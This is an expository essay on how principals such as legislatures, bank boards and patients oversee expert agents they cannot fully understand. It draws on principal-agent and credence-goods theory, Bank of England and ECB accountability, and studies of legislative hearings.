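# How principals have governed systems they could not understand: legislatures, courts, bank boards and patients

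## What it means to control something one does not understand

In economics and political science, a principal is a person or body on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. Clients and lawyers stand in this relation, as do shareholders and managers, or voters and the people they elect. Principals delegate because agents have time and skill that they lack. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, an essay on how the United States Congress handles its agencies, the political scientist Mathew McCubbins divides the drawbacks of delegation into agency costs and agency losses. Agency costs are what the principal spends on paying, managing and watching the agent. Agency losses are what the principal forgoes when the agent's choice differs from what the principal would have wanted.

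Delegation becomes awkward when the principal could not understand the work even with full access to the files. Legislatures, courts, bank boards and patients have faced this problem in different forms.

A legislature passes the laws that govern a spy agency and approves its budget. Most legislators never learn what the agency collects or from whom, because the work is secret.

A legislature gives a central bank a goal, such as stable prices, and lets the bank choose interest rates. Any legislator can look up the inflation rate, but few could say what the interest rate should have been.

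A bank's board approves limits on the risks that its trading desk may take. The directors see the desk's positions mostly as summary figures, which the bank's own staff compute.

A patient signs a form that authorises an operation. She has the specialist's word that she needs it, and often little else.

### Hidden actions and credence goods

All four principals face an information asymmetry, meaning that the agent knows things about the work or its quality that the principal does not. One common form is hidden action, where the principal cannot see what the agent does or how hard he tries. An orchard owner who cannot watch her pickers has this problem, but she can deal with it by weighing the fruit and paying by the kilo, because she can easily judge the result.

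Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, illustrates the usual classes with petrol, which buyers know already, clothes, which they inspect before paying, and wine, which they judge when they drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Many services are credence goods. If a car runs again after a mechanic replaces the engine, the owner knows that the fault is gone, but not whether a small adjustment would have fixed it.

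Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, name three ways an expert can exploit a customer who cannot judge the work: doing too little (undertreatment), doing more than the customer needs (overtreatment), and billing for work never done (overcharging). A check that prevents one kind of fraud can lead the expert to commit another. In their garage example, the customer cannot see the work and pays only if the car runs, so the profitable fraud is to do a minor repair and bill for a major one. If the customer asks for the old parts back, that fraud fails, and the garage makes more money by replacing parts that had nothing wrong with them.

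The best evidence on how often experts recommend unnecessary treatment comes from experiments in which the researchers knew the right answer beforehand. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reports one by Gottschalk and colleagues, who sent the same patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty of them (27.8%) recommended treatment. The researchers counted every such recommendation as fraudulent, though they could not tell over-cautious dentists from dishonest ones. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite an older Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is also consistent with experts overtreating people who know less than they do, but it is weaker evidence because doctors' families may differ from other people in health or in their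 willingness to have surgery.

A credence good is the hardest case for a principal because good results do not show that the agent did good work. A patient who recovers after an operation cannot tell whether she would have recovered without it. Likewise, a legislature that sees no terrorist attack for a year cannot tell whether its surveillance programmes prevented one. Paying agents for good results or dismissing them for bad ones requires judging whether their work caused those results, which neither the patient nor the legislature can do without help.

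### Weber's dilettante, and the reply

The German sociologist Max Weber described this problem in government long before economists named it. His account of bureaucracy appeared after his death in *Economy and Society*, which his wife Marianne published in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021). In *Bureaucracy*, the chapter on officials, Weber wrote that a political master, whether an electorate, a parliament or an absolute monarch, always stands towards the trained official as a "dilettante facing the expert". When Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Officials also widen their advantage through secrecy, which in Weber's view they extend far beyond the diplomacy and war that require it. They prefer an ill-informed parliament and resist its efforts to find things out for itself.

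Weber was less gloomy than that passage alone suggests. He left open whether the power of officials was growing, and he denied that being indispensable makes anyone powerful, since slaves had been indispensable too. He also observed that a constitutional king could control his experts more easily than an absolute one, because he learned things from public criticism that his officials had not told him. Other rulers set up standing councils in which experts kept one another in check. The rulers in these examples remained dilettantes, but they gained some control by having more than one source of information.

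By the 1990s, political scientists had split into two camps over whether legislatures could control the bureaucrats they delegated to. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) objected that each camp assumed its conclusion. One assumed that bureaucrats would use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating meant giving up control. The other assumed that oversight would be enough. Legislatures around the world also hand work to experts and then pass the experts' proposals unamended, which many scholars read as proof that legislatures have lost control. In a companion article, *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argued that it does not prove this.

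In their model, the agent makes a proposal, and the principal either accepts it or keeps the existing policy. Delegation can leave her worse off than the existing policy only if the agent's best proposal for himself differs from the best one for her and she knows too little to tell whether accepting would serve her. If either condition is absent, the worst that can happen is that she misses an improvement.

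A legislator can learn to recognise bad proposals without becoming an expert if she knows something about her informants' incentives. Suppose an informant receives $19 if the legislature adopts policy X, $24 if it adopts Y and $11 if it keeps the existing law, and a lie costs him $10. He will not praise a harmful X, because he would gain only $8 from its adoption, but he will praise a harmful Y, because he would gain $13. A legislator who hears him praise X can therefore infer that it is not harmful, without understanding either policy. Lupia and McCubbins list three other conditions that can help her learn: the informant has taken a visible and costly action, he shares her preferences, or someone is likely to verify what he says.

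This reply answers the claim that delegation must be abdication, but it holds only if the principal has an informant and knows the informant's stakes. Secrecy can leave the agent as her only informant. The reply also did not show that legislatures in general control what they delegate. Lupia and McCubbins compared rules and procedures and concluded that ordinary members of the United States Congress could exert considerable control, while most legislators in Britain and Japan were relatively powerless.

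### Formal and real authority

A principal who lacks information can keep the right to decide but lose effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control "real authority", which goes to whoever has the information.

Their model has one principal, one agent and several possible projects that look alike at the start. At least one of the projects would be a disaster. The agent puts effort into investigating, and with probability *e* he learns what every project would yield. The principal investigates as well and succeeds with probability *E*. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, and the agent's advice makes no difference. If she fails and he succeeds, she approves whatever he recommends, since a blind choice of her own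 might land on the disaster. If both fail, nothing happens. Before she counts the cost of her own effort, her expected gain is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*

Here *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *B* she gets on average from the agent's favourite. The left-hand term covers the decisions she makes herself, and the right-hand term those she rubber-stamps.

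On this account, an uninformed principal can do no better than rubber-stamp the agent's proposal, so doing so need not be a sign of laziness. How much she loses by it depends on *α*, which measures how closely the agent's interests match hers. She rubber-stamps more often when she has too many subordinates to supervise or when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to approve a document if they get involved only once it is finished.

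They note in a footnote that ignorance makes formal authority worthless only if the principal would rather have the agent's project than no project. If some proposals would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can withhold approval until the agent gives her evidence she can check that his is not one of them. A veto can therefore be worth something even to a principal who could not have designed any of the options.

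A principal who informs herself more often, and so overrules her agent more often, can end up worse off because the agent then makes less effort. He works to find good projects partly because he hopes to see his own favourite go ahead, and that effort is rewarded only when the principal doesn't know enough to choose for herself. If her chance of being informed rises from 20% to 50%, his expected reward falls from 80% of its full value to 50%. As an invented example, let *α* be 0.8, and let the agent's chance of success equal the share of decisions that the principal leaves to him. A principal who never investigates then gets 0.8*B*. One who informs herself in 20% of cases gets 0.2*B* from those, plus 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8*B* from the rest, or 0.71*B* in all. At 50% she gets 0.70*B*, and at 80% she gets 0.83*B*, which is more than if she never investigated. The loss at intermediate levels would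 be smaller if the agent cared less about getting his way.

The result holds when nobody knows at the outset which option is the wrong one. Where both sides know beforehand what misconduct would be, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, Aghion and Tirole accept the ordinary view that closer checking makes people behave better. A bank board may therefore reduce its traders' effort by second-guessing their strategies, but it should improve their conduct by looking for concealed losses. When the two sides want very different things, closer checking also gives the agent reason to keep quiet about what he knows, because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule him.

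### Three things a principal may not know

Saying that a principal "does not understand" a system can mean that she does not know how it works, what it is doing, or whether its results are good.

Principals mainly lack different kinds of knowledge in different cases. A legislature that oversees a central bank can see the bank's decisions and the inflation figures, but mostly doesn't know how interest rates act on prices. With a spy agency, legislators know less about what the agency is doing. A member may understand what a wiretap is without knowing whose calls the agency is recording. A patient may know exactly what the surgeon did and still be unable to say whether she needed it. A bank's directors can lack all three kinds of knowledge. They may not understand how a position works, know that the bank holds it, or be able to judge whether it is a good one, since a position that loses money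 only in a rare crisis looks good for years.

Of these kinds of ignorance, not knowing how the system works is probably the least damaging, though it embarrasses principals most. McCubbins holds that legislators can do without mastering technical detail if they have enough information to infer, with some accuracy, whether an agency is serving their interests. Similarly, in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can trust a mechanic's diagnosis if she can verify which repair she received and the garage earns the same profit on every kind of repair, because the mechanic then gains nothing by misleading her. The result also requires that customers be much alike and go ahead with the repair once they have the diagnosis. In both cases, the principal can manage without technical knowledge by knowing what the agent did and relying on the right incentives. Knowing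 whether the results are good is harder to replace, except where the principal's purpose is itself a matter of conduct. For example, an intelligence agency that breaks the law has failed its legislature, however useful its intelligence.

### Telling real control from ritual

A principal has real control when her decisions change what happens and she would decide differently if the agent were not serving her purposes. Approval or review is only a ritual when the outcome would be the same whatever the agent had done.

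Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are harmful and the other 90 are good. A principal who understands nothing and rejects 10% at random, perhaps to look vigilant, stops on average 1 harmful proposal and 9 good ones. Another principal has a signal, which might be a knowledgeable assistant or a well-chosen question, that flags 70% of harmful proposals and 10% of good ones. She rejects whatever it flags, so she stops 7 harmful proposals while losing the same number of good ones.

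The random rejecter affects outcomes, so in a loose sense she has power. But she rejects harmful and good proposals at the same 10% rate, so an agent gains nothing with her by behaving well. The other principal rejects 70% of harmful proposals and 10% of good ones. The difference between those two rates measures the second principal's control, and an outsider who knows only her overall approval rate cannot calculate it.

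| How the principal decides | Harmful proposals she stops (of 10) | Good proposals she stops (of 90) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10% at random | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Rejects what a signal flags: 70% of harmful, 10% of good | 7 | 9 | 84% |
| Rejects 16% at random | 1.6 | 14.4 | 84% |
| Rejects what a sharper signal flags: 7 harmful, 3 good | 7 | 3 | 90% |

In the table, a principal who is guessing and the best-informed principal can both have an approval rate of 90%. A rate of 84% is likewise consistent with either guessing or having a useful signal. Critics who cite a high approval rate as proof of a rubber stamp therefore make the same mistake as officials who cite their refusals as proof of scrutiny, because both infer how well informed a principal is from how often it approves.

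Approval rates are even harder to interpret when agents anticipate the principal's decisions. Suppose the agent learns which 7 harmful proposals the signal in the table's second row would catch, and withholds them. He submits the other 93, the principal rejects 9 good ones, and her approval rate rises from 84% to 90%. If he also learns to withhold those 9, he submits 84 and she approves them all. Her approval rate is then the same as that of someone who signs without reading, but her oversight still blocks the same 7 harmful proposals, because the agent no longer submits them.

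Agents often adjust what they do because they expect their principal to object otherwise. Political scientists call this the law of anticipated reactions, and McCubbins uses it to explain why an agency that Congress never overrules may still be doing what Congress wants. For the same reason, Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts overrulings must correct for the proposals that agents withhold. Counts of oversight hearings can mislead in the same way. McGrath, in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, reasons that a committee may hold few hearings because it agrees with the agency or because hearings are too burdensome, and that the threat of a hearing alone can moderate what an agency does.

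A principal who has approved every proposal can claim that, because of anticipated reactions, her agents no longer dare to send her bad ones, and her record alone cannot disprove this. If she is right, there should be other evidence. Agents are deterred only if they believe she would recognise a bad proposal, so some signal must support that belief, and somebody should be able to say what it is. There should also be drafts that agents withdrew or rewrote before submitting them. The best evidence is a harmful proposal that came to light by some other route, because one can then check what the principal did when it reached her.

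## Setting a goal and judging by results: central banks

Legislators who cannot judge interest-rate decisions can still set a goal for inflation and hold the central bank to it, as many countries do. The bank influences inflation mainly through the interest rate it pays or charges commercial banks. When it raises that rate, borrowing becomes more expensive, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly, often after a year or more.

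*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it may set the final aims of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it may choose how to pursue those aims. A legislature that sets the goal and lets the bank choose the means has given it a mandate. An order to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would leave the bank with neither kind of independence.

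### Four mandates

New Zealand adopted the strictest version. A 1989 Act made price stability the central bank's main task. The finance minister and the governor then agreed on a numerical range for inflation and published it. The governor set interest rates, and the minister could have him dismissed if inflation left the range. The agreement allowed for supply shocks, such as a jump in the oil price. Dismissal was not automatic. Don Brash, governor from 1988 to 2002, kept his post after inflation went above the range in the mid-1990s.

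The United Kingdom reached a similar arrangement in two steps (House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, *Making an independent Bank of England work better*, 2023). In October 1992 the government adopted an inflation target, but the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, still set interest rates on the advice of the governor of the Bank of England. In 1997 a new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, handed those decisions to the Bank. A 1998 Act gave them to a Monetary Policy Committee, which now has nine members.

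Each year the Chancellor sends this committee a letter, called the remit, that states the inflation target. The target was 2.5% in 1997 and has been 2% since 2003, when Brown switched to a price index that gives lower readings. The committee votes on interest rates eight times a year and publishes its minutes. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and stating how long the correction will take. Parliamentary committees also question the governor in public, but no rule requires his dismissal for missing the target.

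The US Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without ranking these goals or setting numerical targets. Debelle and Fischer called this mandate vague and concluded that the Fed has considerable independence in setting its goals. The Fed chose its own inflation target, 2%, in 2012. In the euro area, a treaty puts price stability first, and the European Central Bank (ECB) decides what rate of inflation counts as stable. *Strategy and Tactics of Monetary Policy* names Germany's Bundesbank as the likely model for the ECB's independence. Debelle and Fischer observed that the Bundesbank did not have to account to the legislature for its behaviour at all.

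| | Who picks the inflation figure | What it takes to change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1989 Act | Minister and governor, by published agreement | A new agreement for the figure, an ordinary Act for the goal |
| United Kingdom | Chancellor, in the remit | A letter for the figure, an ordinary Act for the goal |
| United States | The Federal Reserve | An ordinary Act of Congress |
| Euro area | The European Central Bank | A treaty change that every member state ratifies |

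A British Chancellor can change the inflation target by letter. This gives elected politicians control over it, but firms and workers know that a future Chancellor might raise it. Politicians have almost no power to change the euro area's goal, which makes the promise of low inflation easier to believe but leaves voters with little recourse if they come to dislike the goal. Congress can rewrite the Fed's goal whenever it has the votes. Supreme Court rulings of 2026 bear on a separate question, the power to dismiss the Fed's officials.

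### Why politicians give up interest rates

A government could publish an inflation goal and pursue it without an independent bank. Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) gave the best-known argument that this would fail. In the usual textbook version, inflation that nobody expected lifts output for a while, because workers have already agreed their wages and firms find it profitable to hire more of them. The policymaker dislikes inflation, but also wants output to be higher than the economy can sustain. Let *k* be the amount by which he wants output to exceed that level, *a* the output he gains from each point of surprise inflation, and *λ* the weight he puts on output relative to inflation. If both disappointments grow with the square of the miss, inflation ends up above its ideal rate by

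inflation bias = *λ·a·k*

Suppose that *λ* is 0.5, *a* is 1, *k* is 2% and the ideal inflation rate is zero. If everyone expects zero inflation, the policymaker does best by creating 0.67% inflation. People who foresee this will expect 0.67%, and his best choice is then 0.89%. The process stops at 1%, where the harm from a further surprise would equal the gain. Inflation is now permanently higher, but output is no higher than if he had kept his promise. The economist Robert Hall, in a comment printed with Debelle and Fischer's paper, compared the policymaker to a judge who is too lenient because the crime has already happened and no sentence can deter it.

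Barro and Gordon wanted a fixed rule for monetary policy. Debelle and Fischer point out that technicians could carry out such a rule, so an independent bank would be unnecessary. The argument for independence owes more to Kenneth Rogoff (1985), who wanted a central banker free to respond to shocks but "conservative", meaning less concerned about output, relative to inflation, than the public is. If this banker's *λ* is 0.25, the bias falls from 1% to 0.5%. However, the conservative banker does less to protect output from shocks. If a shock would take 3% off output, a policymaker with the public's preferences would let inflation rise by 1 point to hold the fall in output to 2%. The conservative banker would let inflation rise by only 0.6 points, and output would fall by 2.4%. Rogoff's best central banker therefore still gives some weight to output.

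Carl Walsh (1993) found a way to avoid that drawback in theory. His central banker has the same preferences as the public but is penalized in proportion to inflation. Because the temptation to inflate is equally strong in good years and bad, a constant penalty per point of inflation can cancel it exactly. The banker still responds to the shock as the public would like, with 1 point of inflation and a 2% fall in output.

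Walsh's contract suits a legislature that doesn't understand monetary policy, because the legislature needs only the inflation figure and a schedule of penalties to apply it. But the right size for the penalty depends on what the central banker wants. Debelle and Fischer warn that if the government doesn't know this, the banker may aim for less inflation than is good for the public.

The evidence for these theories is mixed. Debelle and Fischer compared 17 industrial countries and found that inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank a price-stability goal and control of its instruments. Rules about who appoints the governor had no significant link with inflation. But countries that especially dislike inflation may both pass such laws and keep inflation low in other ways. In samples that include developing countries, the link between legal independence and low inflation disappears.

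Britain's low inflation after 1997 is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Witnesses told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee that cheap imports from newly opened economies had held prices down everywhere. The UK's statistics office found the same long period of low inflation in 17 countries.

### Poor performance or bad luck

The Lords committee reported that inflation stayed within one point of the target 87% of the time between 1997 and 2021. According to a footnote, this figure treats only overshoots as misses. Inflation fell more than a point below target on 30 occasions up to the end of 2020. If those are monthly readings, they make up about 10% of the period, and inflation was within one point of the target in either direction nearer 77% of the time.

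Even with a correct count, overseers have to separate a poor central bank from an unlucky one. Suppose that a good bank hits its target on average, but that events outside its control move yearly inflation away from the target with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A poor bank faces the same events and adds 1 point of inflation every year. After *n* independent yearly readings, the average miss has a standard error of 1.5/√*n* points. Overseers who want to accuse a good bank wrongly only 5% of the time must wait for an average miss of 1.96 standard errors. They have an even chance of catching the poor bank once that threshold has fallen to 1 point, which takes

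*n* = (1.96 × 1.5)² ≈ 9 readings

For an 80% chance they need a margin of another 0.84 standard errors, which raises *n* to (2.80 × 1.5)², or about 18. The wait is shorter if they look only for inflation that is too high, but the British target applies in both directions.

| Independent yearly readings | Chance of detecting the poor bank, testing for misses in both directions | Chance if overseers test only for high inflation |
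|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 5 | 32% | 44% |
| 9 | 52% | 64% |
| 18 | 81% | 88% |

Real waiting times are longer, because high inflation in one year tends to continue into the next. If half of each year's miss carries over, three calendar years give about as much information as one independent reading. Collecting 9 readings then takes about 27 years, and few governors serve for even a third of that time.

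An open letter also gives the Chancellor little evidence that the bank is poor. On the same assumptions, a good bank would miss the target by more than a point in about 50% of years and the poor bank in about 59%. The explanation in the letter may still be useful to him.

Overseers can shorten the wait by comparing their bank with others that faced the same events. If the comparison removed enough of the shared bad luck to halve the standard deviation, 2 or 3 readings would give an even chance of detection and 4 or 5 would give an 80% chance. The comparison works only if the other banks are doing well, because a mistake that all the banks make looks like bad luck.

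### Several goals, and bond purchases

A central bank with several goals is harder to judge, unless someone has specified how much of one goal it may give up for another. A bank that must pursue stable prices and high employment can excuse inflation of 4% by saying it was protecting jobs, or high unemployment by saying it was fighting inflation.

The British Act of 1998 limited this problem by ranking the goals. The Bank must pursue price stability and, subject to that, support the government's aims for growth and employment. Since 2013 the remit has also required the Monetary Policy Committee to explain the trade-offs it makes when deciding how quickly to bring inflation back to target. Legislators can question this explanation, although the committee still decides the trade-offs.

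Governments later gave the Bank many more duties. After the 2008 financial crisis, it became responsible for supervising banks and guarding against risks to the financial system as a whole. More recent remit letters have asked its committees to consider matters such as climate change. In 2023 the Lords committee recommended that the Treasury shorten the list. One witness, the financial historian Edward Chancellor, argued that even the original target had conflicted with financial stability. In his view, the Bank kept interest rates very low because globalisation was holding prices down, and those low rates encouraged bubbles in housing and other assets.

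Bond purchases are harder still to judge by results. The Bank began quantitative easing (QE) in March 2009 (House of Lords Library, 2021), when interest rates were close to zero and it could not cut them much further. In QE, a central bank creates money to buy financial assets, mostly government bonds, in order to lower longer-term interest rates and so encourage spending. The Bank was due to own £875 billion of government bonds and £20 billion of corporate bonds by the end of 2021, according to UK Parliament's *Lords to debate Economic Affairs Committee’s quantitative easing report* (2021).

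In July 2021 the same Lords committee published *Quantitative easing: a dangerous addiction?*, the report of an inquiry it had opened partly because it thought the programme had received too little scrutiny. The Spectator's *Are we dangerously addicted to quantitative easing* highlighted the committee's worry that QE and its effects were poorly understood. Legislators could see whether inflation was at 2%, but they had no agreed measure of how much a given purchase had contributed to it.

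QE also had effects that an inflation target does not cover. According to UK Parliament's *Bank of England must spell out the risks of QE*, the committee found that purchases had raised asset prices, which benefited people who already owned assets. The committee also feared that politicians would press the Bank not to raise interest rates, because QE had made the government's debt more sensitive to rate changes. Any such pressure did not stop the Bank from raising rates to 5.25% by August 2023, but an outsider cannot tell from the votes alone whether it delayed the increases.

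Taxpayers bear the losses on these bonds under the Deed of Indemnity, a contract between the Treasury and the Bank. Parliament has not been able to read the deed, so it could not judge the terms on which the public had taken on the risk. The Lords committee asked for its publication in 2021 and again in 2023. Rishi Sunak, as Chancellor, refused without giving a reason, and a later minister cited commercially sensitive details. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said that nothing in it would excite people.

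### The inflation of 2021–23

British inflation rose from 0.7% at the start of 2021 to 11.1% in October 2022, the highest rate in 41 years. The Monetary Policy Committee had cut its interest rate to 0.1% in March 2020. In August 2021 it forecast that inflation would reach 4% and then fall back, and called the excess "transitory". No member voted to raise the rate until November 2021, when two did. The committee raised it in December.

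In their July 2021 report, the Lords urged the Bank to explain in more detail why it expected rising inflation to be short-lived, according to the Scottish Financial Review's *UK Central Bank ‘addicted’ to £875bn bond-buying* (2021). They also warned that further bond purchases in a growing economy could feed inflation. The warning from this committee of legislators was useful and came five months before the Bank acted, but it does not prove that they would be right next time. They also had no power to act on it except by publishing.

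Most outside experts also failed to predict the inflation. In February 2021, their average forecast for early 2022 was 1.9%, but inflation was 7% in March 2022. Parliament would therefore have gained little by asking other forecasters for a second opinion.

In its 2023 report, the Lords committee accepted that the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine explained part of the inflation. It blamed the rest on errors, including too much reliance on inadequate forecasting models, and said that central bankers thought too much alike. Some witnesses pointed to the money supply. Its annual growth had risen from 4.8% to 13.4% during 2020, yet the Bank's quarterly reports did not discuss it until August 2022. The economist Ricardo Reis, another witness, replied that groupthink could not explain the Bank's decisions, because its committee members had often voted differently from one another. Bloomberg's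 *UK Lawmakers Urge 5-Yearly BOE Review After Inflation ‘Errors’* reported that the Bank denied it had been too slow.

The Bank's board of directors had meanwhile asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to examine its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank's forecasts since 2015 with those of six other central banks. All seven banks' forecasts had become much less accurate, and to a similar degree. He concluded that worldwide shocks were the main cause and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. He added that if poor methods had contributed, central banks in general shared them. His comparison could therefore show that the Bank was no worse than its peers, but it could not rule out mistakes they had all made.

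Bernanke learned more by looking at how the Bank worked. He and his helpers held about 60 interviews, and he sat in on the committee's policy meetings. He found out-of-date software and significant shortcomings in the Bank's main economic model. Staff also tended to produce each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one, which could hide a change in how the economy worked. Nobody could have found these faults from the inflation figures. In *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) called Bernanke's language diplomatic but said his report exposed "some deep-seated failings", and they added a few more.

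The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, and in January 2026 it published a *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) on its own past errors. Three months later, during another energy shock, its quarterly report contained three scenarios and no central forecast, as committee member Alan Taylor pointed out in *Central reservations* (2026). Bernanke had suggested publishing scenarios along with a central forecast. Scenarios give a truer picture of uncertainty, but legislators may find them harder to use as a check. Legislators can compare a single forecast with what happened, whereas a scenario may prove wrong only because its assumptions did not come true. The 2% inflation target did not change, so legislators could still judge the Bank against it.

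### Whose choices are in the goal

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defends this kind of delegation within limits. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he argues that a legislature should hand a task to independent officials only if it can state a goal that it can monitor, and if the public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled. He also requires a reason to doubt that politicians would keep their promises, as in Barro and Gordon's argument, and good grounds to expect that the officials' instruments will work. In his view, the officials should not have to make large choices about values or about who gains and loses, and the legislature must be able to oversee them.

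Setting interest rates to meet an inflation target comes close to satisfying these conditions. Large-scale bond purchases satisfy them less well, because their effects are uncertain and they favour people who own assets. Tucker told the Lords committee that a crisis is also when independence is most useful. If a minister had been setting interest rates after 2008, he said, investors would have expected the government to finance its spending through inflation.

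Critics reply that even a simple inflation target involves political choices, including the choice of number. Charles Goodhart, who helped to design New Zealand's target, told the committee that 2% had seemed low enough for people not to notice inflation, but that in hindsight he would have preferred 1% or even 0.5%. A Chancellor can overrule such judgements by changing the target. However, witnesses in 2023 agreed that raising it while inflation was high would destroy confidence in it, which makes this power hardest to use at such times.

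How quickly to correct inflation is a larger choice. A bank that brings inflation back to 2% within a year and one that takes three years can both claim to have met the target, but the faster one will usually put more people out of work. Debelle and Fischer estimated that Germany lost output worth 21% of a year's GDP to lower inflation by 6 points between 1981 and 1986, while the United States lost 16% to lower it by almost 9 points between 1980 and 1984. They found no such trade-off in their wider comparison of countries, so the contrast is only suggestive. They still concluded that a bank isolated from politics should not decide how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation.

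They proposed a clearer mandate and more accountability, while leaving the bank in charge of interest rates. Tucker's conditions similarly leave choices about values to elected politicians. The two sides therefore disagree less about who should set interest rates than about whether politicians have made the choices that the mandate leaves open.

The Lords committee feared a "democratic deficit" and proposed that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years. Five annual readings would give only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the poor bank in the example above. The review would be more useful for the remit than for performance, because legislators do not need to understand monetary policy to say how quickly they want inflation back at 2% and how much unemployment they would accept on the way.

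## Questioning experts in public hearings

Inflation figures can take decades to expose a poor central bank, so legislators also question the bank's head in public. The president of the ECB appears four times a year before the European Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs. These hearings, called the Monetary Dialogue, began in 1999. The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies twice a year to a committee of each house of Congress. The governor of the Bank of England and some of his colleagues answer questions from the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons.

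The witness at such a hearing knows far more about monetary policy than almost anyone asking the questions. A legislator can still use a question to obtain a fact, to make the witness justify a decision on the record, or to demand a change. Her question can also help people outside the room, since an economist who reads the transcript may find a flaw that no legislator noticed, and anyone can later compare a forecast with what happened. The ECB describes the dialogue as a way for citizens and their representatives to judge its performance.

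A question helps an uninformed questioner only if a badly run central bank would find it harder to answer than a well-run one. Any governor will say yes if asked whether he is confident in his policy. A request to explain last year's forecasting errors is more useful. Suppose legislators think their bank is equally likely to be well or badly run, and that outside economists would accept a well-run bank's explanation 90% of the time and a badly run bank's 60% of the time. If the economists accept the explanation, the probability that the bank is well run rises only from 50% to 60%. If they reject it, the probability falls to 20%. Legislators learn more from a bad answer than from a good one because a competent witness can usually produce a decent answer.

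### Congress and the European Parliament

Many scholars have advised the European Parliament to copy Congress, whose hearings look tougher. Members of Congress sit on a raised platform, and the Fed chair sits alone at a table below them. In the European Parliament, the ECB president sits on the podium beside the committee's chair, and members ask questions from the floor. *Is the grass really greener on the other side?* (Akbik, 2025) tested this advice by comparing eight regular hearings from each legislature between March 2020 and March 2022, when both central banks were fighting the economic effects of the pandemic with similar measures.

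She sorted 1,014 questions by what the legislator wanted, from the weakest demand to the strongest: an opinion, information, a justification, a change of policy, or a sanction against someone responsible. She also recorded whether each question was a follow-up. She sorted the answers by whether the witness agreed to a change, defended a decision with reasons, gave information or views, or avoided the question.

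| | ECB president | Fed chair |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions per hearing | 29 | 96 (Senate), about 100 (House) |
| Answers that agreed to a change | 6% | 2% |
| Answers that defended a decision with reasons | 41% | 7% |
| Answers that gave information or views | 44% | 89% |
| Answers that avoided the question | 9% | 2% |

Congress asked 3.4 times as many questions as the European Parliament and followed up more often, but it mostly sought information. Members of the European Parliament asked for opinions, information and justifications in nearly equal shares. They sometimes also asked for changes, mainly on climate policy. Akbik concludes that the European Parliament held its central bank to a higher standard, although its hearings were less intense.

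The percentages exaggerate the difference, because Fed chair Jerome Powell answered many more questions than Christine Lagarde of the ECB. Assuming one answer per question, Powell defended a decision about 7 times per hearing and Lagarde about 12 times, and each agreed to a change about twice. Powell's low percentage also doesn't show that he was evasive, since witnesses have little reason to explain decisions when nobody asks them to.

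Some questioners asked for facts they already had because they wanted the expert to confirm them in public. Senator Elizabeth Warren did this in 2020 when she asked Fed chair Powell whether jobs were coming back at the same rate for Black and White Americans. When he said no, she supplied the unemployment rates herself. Such confirmation can be useful, but she did not ask him to defend anything the Fed had done.

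Akbik's coding measures whether a witness gave reasons, but even a full justification can turn out to be wrong. In June 2021 Luis Garicano, a Spanish MEP, asked Lagarde why she thought there was only a moderate risk of high inflation spreading from the United States. He added that he did not really know how the public's expectations of inflation stay stable. Lagarde answered in 515 words. Euro-area inflation passed 10% in October 2022. Much of that inflation came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, so it does not prove her reasoning wrong.

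Akbik's comparison excludes the extra hearings Congress held in 2020 and 2021 on the Fed's emergency lending, because the European Parliament had no equivalent. Excluding them probably lowered the share of questions to Powell about unusual measures such as bond purchases, which was 10%, compared with 23% for Lagarde.

Akbik suggests, but does not test, that Congress may ask weaker questions because it has stronger powers. Congress can rewrite the Fed's mandate, while the European Parliament can neither change the ECB's mandate nor veto appointments. In 2012 MEPs voted against Yves Mersch's nomination to the ECB's Executive Board, and governments appointed him anyway. If this explanation is right, MEPs ask for justifications because they can do little else, and tougher questions are a poor guide to which legislature has more control.

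### Keeping to the subject

Jean-Claude Trichet, ECB president two before Lagarde, told MEPs in 2011 that he had expected questions about inflation forecasts and interest rates, but that many had been about matters outside the ECB's responsibilities.

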